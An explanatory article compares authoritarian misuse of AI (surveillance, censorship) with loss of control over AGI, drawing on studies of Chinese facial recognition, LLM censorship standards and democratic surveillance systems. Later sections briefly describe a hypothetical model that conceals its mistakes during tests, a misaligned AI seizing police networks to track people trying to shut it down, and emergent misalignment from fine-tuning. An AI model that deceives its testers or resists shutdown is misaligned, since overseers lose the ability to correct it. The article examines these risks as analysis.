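# Authoritarian misuse of AI and the risk from AGI: how the two concerns are weighed against each other

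## What are the two concerns, and why are they set against each other?

Authoritarian misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by people who hold or seek state power to surveil, censor, manipulate or repress others. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. Since the mid-2010s, researchers, campaigners and officials have argued over which of these dangers deserves more attention and whether work on one helps or hinders work on the other. They have mostly framed the argument more broadly, as near-term versus long-term risk or AI ethics versus AI safety, for example, which causes much of the confusion.

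### The two dangers

It is authoritarian misuse of AI when, for example, police run facial recognition on street cameras during a demonstration and arrest the people it identifies simply for attending. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) lists voice recognition, predictive policing, and affect recognition, which tries to read a person's emotions from tiny facial movements, as other tools that a state can use in the same way. None of this requires very advanced AI, and the harm can occur when the software works exactly as its operators want.

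Loss of control usually comes up in connection with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. People can switch off a weak system that misbehaves, but a system with broad and superior abilities might prevent them from doing so. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives a much-repeated example. People ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody in the story intends harm, but the designers gave the machine a faulty goal and it had the power to achieve it. Avoiding such errors is the task of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so.

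Specialists in AI governance therefore tend to treat the police force as an example of misuse and the calculating device as an example of an accident. Better engineering can prevent an accident, but a police force with a working system and bad intentions is a problem for politics and law. This is one reason the two dangers have attracted different professions.

### What makes a risk existential

People who worry about AGI often describe it as an existential risk, so the meaning of that term matters for the comparison. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and calls a risk existential only if it is both global and terminal. He defines it as one "where an adverse outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his book on the subject, the philosopher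 Toby Ord defines it more briefly as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopt his definition. It includes extinction without mentioning it, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

These definitions cover more than extinction. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) names three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would belong to the third. The worst case of authoritarian misuse is therefore an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so the two concerns overlap by definition.

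The two concerns have overlapped since the beginning of the literature. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue includes a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to protect itself from revolt. Elsewhere, it lists "flawed superintelligence" and "repressive totalitarian global regime" next to each other, under a heading for futures that achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom also sketches a case that belongs to both concerns, in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and uses it to form a world government.

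*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) considers whether a dictatorship must be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe. Its example is a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If humanity's "potential" means the best future still possible, the takeover has destroyed none of it, because freedom remains possible. Greaves thinks this is the wrong result and prefers to compare expected values, which are found by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability and adding the results. As a simplified illustration, suppose a free future is worth 100, and extinction and a lasting dictatorship are each worth 0. If people were confident of a free future before the takeover, the expected value was 100. Afterwards it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The takeover is therefore a loss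 of 99, compared with 100 for extinction, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even though it might be overthrown. This definition can also be applied just after a takeover, when nobody could know for certain that the dictatorship would last.

Most repression in the world today falls far short of this standard. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible" but would still count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes him for setting the bar far too high and treating mass suffering as a lesser class of event. Bostrom does say that an endurable risk may be very serious. But anyone who allocates money and effort by his categories will rank a ten-year terror below a modest chance of extinction, which many people who work on human rights find unacceptable. The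 shared definition covers only the extreme end of authoritarian misuse, so it does not settle what to do about the police force and its cameras.

### How the quarrel grew

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the division to the early decades of AI research. In 1965 I. J. Good warned of an "ultraintelligent" machine that would improve itself until it left human intelligence far behind. When early predictions of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and many came to think they would lose respectability if they talked about anything more ambitious. Baum uses "futurists" for people who want attention to go to radically transformative future AI, and "presentists" for those who want it to go to existing and near-term AI.

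Two developments sharpened the disagreement in the 2010s. Deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers, began to yield useful products, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led readers to take seriously the idea that machines might one day overpower people. Presentists responded publicly. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that the warnings were a distraction from the discrimination that machine learning was already building into workplaces and courts. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not merit attention. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that a danger that far off can still deserve attention.

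Baum describes the motives of both sides fairly. Many futurists believe that all lives count equally, including future ones, and conclude that whatever could alter the whole future must come first. Presentists want to work on real systems and problems they can describe with some confidence. Baum finds it ironic that people oppose racial bias on the same principle of equality that makes futurists willing to pass over it in favour of the far future.

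Efforts to reconcile the two sides began early. Baum (2016) argued that people don't need to choose between near and distant threats, because some actions address both. In a later paper he named three: persuading more AI researchers to care about how their work affects society, doing technical research on making any AI more beneficial, and making policy that covers all AI. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the divide a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations formed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on immediate problems could benefit from the other side's forecasting. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Stix and Maas borrowed from law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which parties support the same measure without agreeing on the reasons for it.

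A public dispute still broke out in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that asked for a temporary halt in AI development and warned of digital minds that not even their creators could control. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected to both. The legal scholar Ryan Calo replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up inequality, the decay of reliable information and the exploitation of natural resources. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" and suspected an attempt to slow or distort the European Union's AI Act. *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. The claim that talk of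 existential risk from AI draws attention away from its present harms is called the distraction hypothesis.

In September 2023 the essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the field into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who want action on present harms, and "warriors", who speak of national security and competition. The essay leans towards the reformers, so its portrait of the doomsayers is not neutral. None of the three factions was defined by concern about repression by governments. The reformers included surveillance among the harms that AI makes worse, alongside misinformation and inequity, but discrimination and labour conditions dominated their list. The warriors pointed to a surveillance-rich China as the rival that the United States must not allow to win.

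Some individuals also took both concerns seriously. *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, an entry in a collection of questions and answers on AI safety, names several researchers who work mainly on misalignment but still rate AI-enabled surveillance among the most salient risks from near-term AI. Some critics have also softened their language. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated systems on society, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks are serious, but objects that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

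### Why "near-term" and "long-term" fit badly

Baum tried to give the time labels a firm meaning in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote and use his definitions:

- Near-term AI is AI that "already exists" or that is "actively under development with a clear path to being built and deployed".
- Long-term AI is "AI that has at least human-level general intelligence".
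- Mid-term AI is whatever falls between the two, with some room for overlap.

Near-term AI is defined by what engineers can build now and long-term AI by how capable a system is, so neither definition sets firm dates. Baum pointed out that a bomber carrying today's targeting software in the 2050s would still be using near-term AI, and that long-term AI might arrive fairly soon. He also warned that his categories reflected how things looked in 2019 and 2020 and would shift.

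Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, raised the more basic objection that writers used the two labels for a mixture of four things: how advanced the AI is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A topic can be low on one and high on another. For example, present-day software might do damage that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that researchers may neglect such cases because neither label fits, and they place most of their own work in this category. A regime that used existing surveillance tools to make itself very hard to remove would be another case of near-term technology with long-term effects.

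Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive weakens the labels further. Baum reports in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* that several surveys had asked AI researchers when they expected machines with human or superhuman abilities. Their answers ranged over many decades, from dates that might fall within the near term to dates much later. Baum also doubts how reliable such surveys are, because earlier predictions about AI have often been unreliable and it is not clear that AI researchers, or anyone else, are experts on this question.

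A forecast of AGI will move from long-term to near-term as time passes, even if the predicted date stays the same. In 2016, Etzioni proposed a cut-off of 25 years, beyond which AGI would not merit attention. AGI predicted for 2050 fell outside that period in 2016, when the period ended in 2041, but falls inside it in 2026, when the period ends in 2051.

### Three questions in one dispute

The dispute about authoritarian misuse and AGI often runs three questions together.

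- **Which danger is larger?** The answer depends on how probable each outcome is, how bad it would be and how long it would last.
- **Does one danger cause the other?** Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that AI already in use can be an existential risk factor, a condition that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or harder to answer.
- **Does attention to one danger cost the other?** Here the relevant evidence is about newspapers, voters, budgets and laws, and the probability of an AI takeover has no direct bearing on it.

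Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Knowing whether AGI or surveillance is the larger danger would not settle whether Crawford's charge of distraction is correct. A person might also think loss of control is the worse prospect and still work on surveillance first, because she believes that repressive governments would handle advanced AI recklessly. A survey showing that the public can worry about both dangers at once would neither support nor refute that causal claim.

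## How far does AI already strengthen state surveillance and censorship?

Loss of control over an AGI is still a forecast, but police forces and censors have been buying AI for about a decade. Researchers can study their contracts, job advertisements and technical standards, and testimony from people the police arrested. These sources are much better evidence of what governments bought than of what the purchases achieved.

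### What AI changes

State surveillance used to be limited by labour, because even if a state could put up cameras and copy messages in bulk, people still had to watch the footage and read the messages. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) recalls that after Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's mass data collection, the one success the agency could show Congress for the billions of dollars it had spent was helping to catch an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. It had gathered more data than it could analyse. Ball adds that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watches what they record.

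AI reduces the labour of surveillance at several points, beginning with identification. A facial-recognition program converts a picture of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for faces in a database, and reports a match if the two are similar enough. It can check everyone who walks past a camera, far more people than an officer could check by eye. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), cites a Chinese police newspaper's account of such a system in Hangzhou. The system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and alerted the police, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

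A name is more useful to the police when they can link it to other records. Several Chinese cities run a "city brain", a platform that pools video, sensor readings and government data. The one in Shanghai's Pudong district shared more than 8,000 video channels with the police in 2019. A procurement document for part of that network listed software to spot illegal parking and street vendors, monitor crowds in real time and raise an alarm, but did not specify which crowds should trigger the alarm. A city that buys a system for traffic and street cleaning can therefore already have most of what it needs to monitor a demonstration.

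Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, extend this to text and speech. A keyword search finds a forbidden word, but a language model can also pick out a complaint that avoids the word, summarise thousands of posts, or turn a mass of case notes into a report. Many Chinese police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added DeepSeek models to their systems, often to assess risk and dispatch officers. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage, and that the models have probably been most useful so far for sorting large amounts of data quickly enough for officials to act on it.

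The same abilities serve censorship. Software can screen a post before anyone sees it, delete it within seconds, or leave it up and push it so far down the feed that few people find it. A chatbot can also decline a political question or answer it with the official view.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether these tools work comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which tests whether unrest leads local governments in China to buy facial recognition, and whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The researchers identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and found about 28,000 by police and other security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang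 province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. Comparing troubled places with quiet ones would mislead, because a rich, fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for software. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, security purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

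As a further check, the researchers used the weather, since a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest happens on a given day but has no obvious connection with a police department's software budget. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of weather conditions that best predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. When they looked only at unrest that the weather helped to explain, the effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

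To find out whether the technology suppressed unrest, they turned the question around. If two prefectures have the same protest-friendly weather, does the one with more police AI see less unrest? Leaving out the control terms, their result looks like this, with everything in standard deviations:

Unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI stock)

Here "weather" means how favourable conditions are to unrest, and "AI stock" means how much AI the local security agencies had bought by the end of the previous quarter, with the average set at zero. The effect of the weather is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average AI stock. It falls to 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, or about a quarter less, where the stock is one standard deviation above average. The estimate is not very precise. In this simplest version, it is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, though it reaches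 the 5% level once the researchers allow for differences in population.

Several other results support the finding. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern or well-run local government. Surveillance cameras alone did not suppress unrest, but cameras with facial recognition cut the effect of weather on unrest by at least half. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later and put a larger share of new recruits in desk jobs, as one would expect if software were taking over surveillance work.

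The purchases also helped the firms. Within two years of a first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, some of them for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Beraja and colleagues call the resulting cycle "AI-tocracy", because the regime's spending on repression funds better AI, which helps it to repress.

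Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, so a prefecture that bought AI may have changed its policing in other ways that the checks missed. Censorship might also have kept some protests out of the news, but this is less of a concern because the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors don't consider equally sensitive. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their data end in 2020, before language models came into wide use.

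### Language models as censors and clerks

The main sources include no comparable causal study of language models, but they offer a good deal of evidence about what officials want from them. A new Chinese national standard requires companies to test a chatbot on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden topics and fewer than 5% of harmless questions on subjects such as culture and history. A companion set of test questions classes "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. Officially, these requirements come under AI safety. In The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, ASPI has objected that Silicon Valley's use of the phrase leaves out abuse by governments.

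The ASPI team also asked six versions of Chinese models and two American models to describe 200 images. Most were on subjects likely to attract censorship, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the rest were harmless images for comparison. The Chinese models more often refused to answer or left out the sensitive details. Some refused even when they ran on servers in the United States, so at least part of the censorship is built into the models rather than added by the host. However, OpenAI's ChatGPT also moderated its answers, and the DeepSeek model was small enough that it may not have recognised what some of the pictures meant.

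Software now does much of the censorship on Chinese social media but has not replaced people. It screens posts first and passes doubtful ones to human reviewers, who are better at recognising satire and coded speech and at adjusting to sudden changes in what the Party will tolerate. In a sample of 100 job advertisements for reviewers from 2025, employers still asked for "political acumen", and the most common salary was only ¥3,000 to ¥6,000 a month (about US$420 to $840). The job often included reporting the software's mistakes to the engineers, which helps train the system that may later do more of the reviewers' work. The ASPI team expects the need for human reviewers to shrink.

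China's automated censorship industry grows partly because the law makes companies censor their own platforms. Large firms such as Tencent and Baidu have built moderation software and sell it to smaller ones that would struggle to build their own. Languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan have too few speakers to attract the same investment, and commercial models handle them badly. The state therefore pays for the work itself, for example at a laboratory founded in 2023 at Minzu University in Beijing, which develops models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Millions of people who post in these languages have so far been partly out of reach of automated censorship because software processed their languages poorly.

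Governments can also use language models to monitor officials. Prosecutors in Shanghai use a system that recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who prefers probation when the system recommends prison has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. Ryan and colleagues point out that China's conviction rate was already 99.7% in 2024 and conclude that AI worsens existing threats in the courts without creating a new kind.

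Much of the evidence in the ASPI study comes from procurement notices, state media and companies' advertising. Police bureaus and software vendors have reasons to exaggerate, so these documents are good evidence of intentions and purchases but weaker evidence of performance. ASPI is a security think tank, and the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study.

OpenAI's reports on misuse of its products describe China-linked users seeking help with surveillance from its models. The February 2025 report described an operation that claimed to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The operation's members used OpenAI's models to correct code and write sales material for their monitoring tool. In October, IT Brew (2025) reported that people linked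 to Chinese government entities had asked ChatGPT for help with large-scale monitoring, such as analysing social media data.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case study of what the company calls China's "cyber special operations". According to Taiwan News's account of the case study, one user referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Operators once posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law. They also forged US county court documents to get posts taken down, but never fully carried out the plan.

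In these cases the operators mostly used the model for routine drafting, debugging and summarising. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators usually combine AI with older tools and may use several companies' models. OpenAI can therefore see only part of an operation, and closing an account may not stop it. The company also presents itself as a builder of "democratic AI", so it has an interest in publicising Chinese abuses.

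### Surveillance in democracies

In the United States, government agencies can buy much of the information that an authoritarian state would collect by order. Apps, shops and websites gather data about their customers, and data brokers buy, combine and resell it. Agencies treat this as an ordinary purchase that needs no warrant, and some legislators have tried to close that gap.

A purchased dataset can reveal who is behind an anonymous account. If someone uses a social media account even once to log in to a delivery service, the login ties that account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Ball explains how an agency could repeat this for everyone who posts about a protest, trace their contacts, and add their photos to a facial recognition system before the protest begins. A language model can quickly match records that would take far too long to match by hand.

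Ball's opening story, in which federal agents use all these methods to crush protests against immigration raids, is hypothetical. He argues that the technology already exists and is widely used, and that only policy and budgets now prevent such a crackdown. He bases this on conversations with current and former police staff, former intelligence agents and people in AI companies. These conversations are good evidence that such a system is possible, but they do not show that any agency has combined all the parts.

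Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six systems that governments and police have used. They followed each one through ten stages, from the first idea to the present day, using audits, procurement notices, human rights reports and press investigations.

| System | Place and use | What Sania and colleagues report | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States: reading licence plates | Officers give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective | Expanding |
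| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom: finding suspects in the street | Operators have wide discretion, and guidance is a patchwork | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam: detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often | City officials closed it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Gaza: recommending military targets for Israel | A 10% error rate; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target | Reportedly no longer in use |
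| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China: monitoring residents, above all Uyghurs | It combines biometric, medical, location and other records, and uses crude rules to decide on detention | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow: face-recognition payment on the metro | By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people over protests | Expanding |

Some of the same weaknesses appear under very different governments. Officials link databases built for other purposes and rely on human checks that do little. For example, the Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a quicker way to pay for the metro, and the police then used it to find protesters. Some past protesters said that officers arrested them shortly before public holidays, when no protest had yet begun. The American licence-plate network poses a different problem because its customers, including businesses, homeowners' associations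 and private citizens, own the data that the cameras collect locally, and informal sharing gives federal agencies a way around state laws that limit access to it.

The comparison can't show that democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation, looked for features that enable abuse, and left the features that restrain it for later work. Their cases suggest restraints matter. The only system that officials are confirmed to have shut down was in Amsterdam, where outside evaluators could examine it and the city published the results.

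They also argue that the harms they describe do not depend on highly capable models. The IJOP, for example, reportedly used simple rules to select people for detention. They conclude that governments should treat authoritarian uses of AI as a present risk, whatever happens with the most advanced models. If they are right, slowing AGI development would do little to reduce existing surveillance.

### Does prediction have a built-in weakness?

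In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept that AI can make repression cheaper and faster, at least in the short run, but they doubt the stronger claim that it lets rulers predict opposition and prevent it. A program that estimates how risky a person is needs a threshold, a score above which the police act. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may turn against the government, while a high one misses more opponents. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better engineering cannot remove it.

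The dilemma is severe because serious opponents are rare. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are organising against the government, and a program identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The police receive a list of 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people. If officials raise the threshold so that the program wrongly flags only 0.1%, it may identify only half of the organisers. The list then contains 500 organisers and about 10,000 innocent people, and the other 500 organisers are free to continue.

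Human behaviour makes this worse. People wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats. Because their superiors judge them on stability, local officials have reasons to overreact to small signs of trouble and to manipulate the figures they send to Beijing. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the result to be "threshold whiplash", in which the state tightens control at sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it when people object. Their example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. After nearly three years of strict lockdowns, people protested across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

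The example is less convincing than the theory. It shows a government reversing an unpopular policy, but the lockdowns covered whole districts, and the government could have imposed and abandoned them without predictive AI.

China's chatbot standard fits the theory better, because it limits both failures to refuse, which let forbidden speech through, and unnecessary refusals, which make a model useless to ordinary customers. Companies' continued hiring of human censors also fits, since it shows that they don't trust software with difficult cases. The theory is also consistent with Beraja and colleagues' study, in which a large stock of police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by only about a quarter.

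The same study is also the best evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which wrongful arrests provoke enough anger to cancel the benefits of surveillance. Prefectures with more police AI had less unrest. One reason may be that facial recognition often has an easier task than prediction. Police can use it to identify who was at yesterday's protest without guessing what anyone will do next, though a match can still be wrong. People who expect the police to identify them may also stay at home, even if the cameras are less accurate than they believe. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this exaggerated belief a "panopticon bluff" and urge democracy activists to challenge it.

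Better software could also make the dilemma less severe without removing it. If the program in the invented city still caught 90% of the organisers but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would list about 1,000 innocent people instead of 100,000. About half the names would still be wrong, but few rulers would give up the tool for that reason. It is uncertain whether real programs can become that accurate, since there are few genuine organisers to train them on and those organisers try to hide.

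Anastasopoulos and Lian also assume that punishing innocent people harms a government, which is not always true. Ryan and colleagues note that early versions of the IJOP in Xinjiang wrongly classed some people as high risk, and police officers had orders to follow its results without question. Under Anastasopoulos and Lian's theory, these errors should have led to a backlash and then a retreat. But Sania and colleagues list the IJOP among the systems that are still expanding. Its targets were mostly Uyghurs, a minority of about 12 million in a country of 1.4 billion, who had little power to punish the government for its mistakes.

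## Does present-day repression make loss of control more likely?

Slowing AGI may do little about existing surveillance, but reducing repression might still make AGI less dangerous. Writers who argue this treat today's misuse of AI as an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely even if it wouldn't cause one directly. A war between great powers is a common example, because it might not destroy humanity but could push the countries involved to develop or use nuclear and biological weapons. If repression affects loss of control in a similar way, a more repressive world is more likely to lose control of AGI than an otherwise similar world with less repression. Nobody can compare two such worlds, so the argument depends on explaining how repression would lead to loss of control and checking each step.

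### Where the surveillance arrow leads

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen looked for such paths in three relationships. They fear an AI arms race between states, which would discourage international cooperation and reward developers who skip safety precautions. They also worry that governments are losing their dominance over companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $183 billion in one year, enough to rank 54th among countries by GDP. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Between states and citizens, they stress the change brought by AI surveillance. They cite Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found such surveillance in every major region of the world, under governments from closed autocracies to advanced democracies.

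Their diagram draws arrows from present-day AI, through these relationships and a few other channels, to recognised existential risks. Its main arrows are these:

| Channel | What AI may bring about | Where the arrows end |
|---|---|---|
| State and state | An arms race, or a war between great powers | Misaligned AGI, nuclear and biological weapons, and less money and attention for other dangers |
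| State and company | Lobbying and struggles over regulation | Worse political decisions |
| State and citizen | Mass surveillance | A stable repressive regime |
| Social media | Polarisation and false information | Worse political decisions, pandemics and environmental disaster |

In the diagram, only the arms race leads directly to misaligned AGI. Surveillance leads to a stable repressive regime, which is an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition but a different one from loss of control. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen rate surveillance as a smaller concern than rivalry between states because it affects one of their six sources of risk, while rivalry affects five. They call this ranking highly uncertain, and it is also crude because counting arrows ignores how strong each effect is.

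The diagram does allow for an indirect route by which repression could make loss of control more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat bad political decisions as a general risk factor that raises the danger from every source, including AGI. But they trace those decisions to polarised social media and corporate lobbying, not to police cameras. Anyone who claims that repression leads to loss of control has to add links that are not in the diagram.

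### Collapse without a takeover

Another argument is that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, reports a typology by Clarke that separates AI that worsens existential risk factors from misaligned AI that seeks power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, draws a similar distinction. On the "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt event that ends humanity or ruins its prospects. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

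Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Forged media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching. When governments increase surveillance, people resist, and the governments respond with more surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

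Kasirzadeh answers the objection that humanity has recovered from past collapses of civilisations by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model these feedback loops and test the models against historical data.

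The scenario ends in social collapse without any machine escaping human control. If Kasirzadeh is right, surveillance adds to existential risk even if AGI never arrives, which is a reason to oppose it apart from any concern about AGI. A society in that condition would presumably also cope badly with a misaligned AGI, but this inference from the scenario needs a mechanism to support it. Four political mechanisms are plausible.

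### Hidden accidents and silenced experts

Suppose engineers at a state-backed laboratory discover that a new model has been concealing its mistakes during tests. In an open society, they can warn colleagues, journalists or legislators. If they could be jailed for criticizing a national project, they may keep quiet, and their leaders will approve the model based on a false report. Other laboratories will also miss the chance to learn from the failure.

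Repression can clearly distort information that rulers and the public need, but the evidence for this comes from outside AI. In 1986 the Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Anastasopoulos and Lian noted that officials in China have reasons to manipulate the stability figures they send to Beijing. These examples do not establish whether repression has distorted information inside AI laboratories.

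Several steps in this argument may be wrong. Censors care most about political speech and may leave engineers free to discuss technical faults. Companies in democracies can also hide accidents, for commercial reasons. Nor are models from democracies always more open. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so foreign researchers could examine it in detail. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot distinguish a closed model's own behaviour from the effects of the company's external filters.

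### Weak courts and legislatures

If controlling AGI requires binding rules, someone must be able to enforce them against powerful companies and the state itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that even democracies with strong oversight often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programmes. They ask how such governments will handle more powerful technology if they cannot meet their own standards for current systems.

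A state with weak courts can still impose detailed requirements on AI companies, as China's chatbot standard shows. An authoritarian ruler who took loss of control seriously could stop a dangerous project by decree, without waiting for a legislature. But if the ruler does not take it seriously, or if the state runs the project, no judge, opposition party or newspaper can force a halt. Repression therefore makes the outcome depend more on the judgement of a few people, which could turn out better or worse than slow democratic regulation. There is a reasonable case that repression raises the risk on average, since nobody can correct the ruler's mistakes, but it rests on general principles about government rather than findings about AI.

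### Rivalry between states

Repression contributes to rivalry mainly by causing fear abroad. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote the AI Now Institute, a research group, which observed that Americans commonly justify the urgency of "beating" China by assuming that the United States would build better values into its AI. A government that believes it is racing a tyranny is less willing to wait for long safety tests. If developers are still rushing these tests when they build AGI, they may release a system with faults they had no time to find.

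Rivalry also makes joint research harder. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) proposes an international network of laboratories to research safe and defensive AI. Governments that see each other as enemies will be reluctant to share that research, even when all of them would benefit.

This is the only one of the four political mechanisms that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connect directly to misaligned AGI. But they do not measure how much safety work a race displaces, and repression is only one cause of such a race. States would compete for military and economic advantage even if all of them were democracies. Companies have their own reasons to hurry, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought in 2022 that companies might already be racing each other. Political reform in China might ease the rivalry without ending it.

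### More for a misaligned AI to seize

A police platform that pools cameras, medical files and location records gives great power to whoever controls it. A misaligned AI that gained access could find and track the people trying to switch it off. Autonomous weapons would let it act against them, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect an arms race to increase investment in such weapons. In Kasirzadeh's account of the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence first acquires computing resources and then spreads through economic networks and infrastructure, helped by the close connections between modern systems.

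The argument for this mechanism rests on scenarios, and the mechanism may matter less the more capable the AI is. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, factories and energy grids are enough, and every country has them. A superintelligence that could defeat the security of a police network probably would not need the network. A ready-made system of control would be more useful to a moderately capable AI that could not build its own. The danger also depends on how centralised and connected a system is, under any form of government. Democracies build large connected systems too, and a secretive security service may keep its network separate from all others.

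### Can censorship damage a model's other behaviour?

The technical mechanism is easier to test. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples in one narrow area can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

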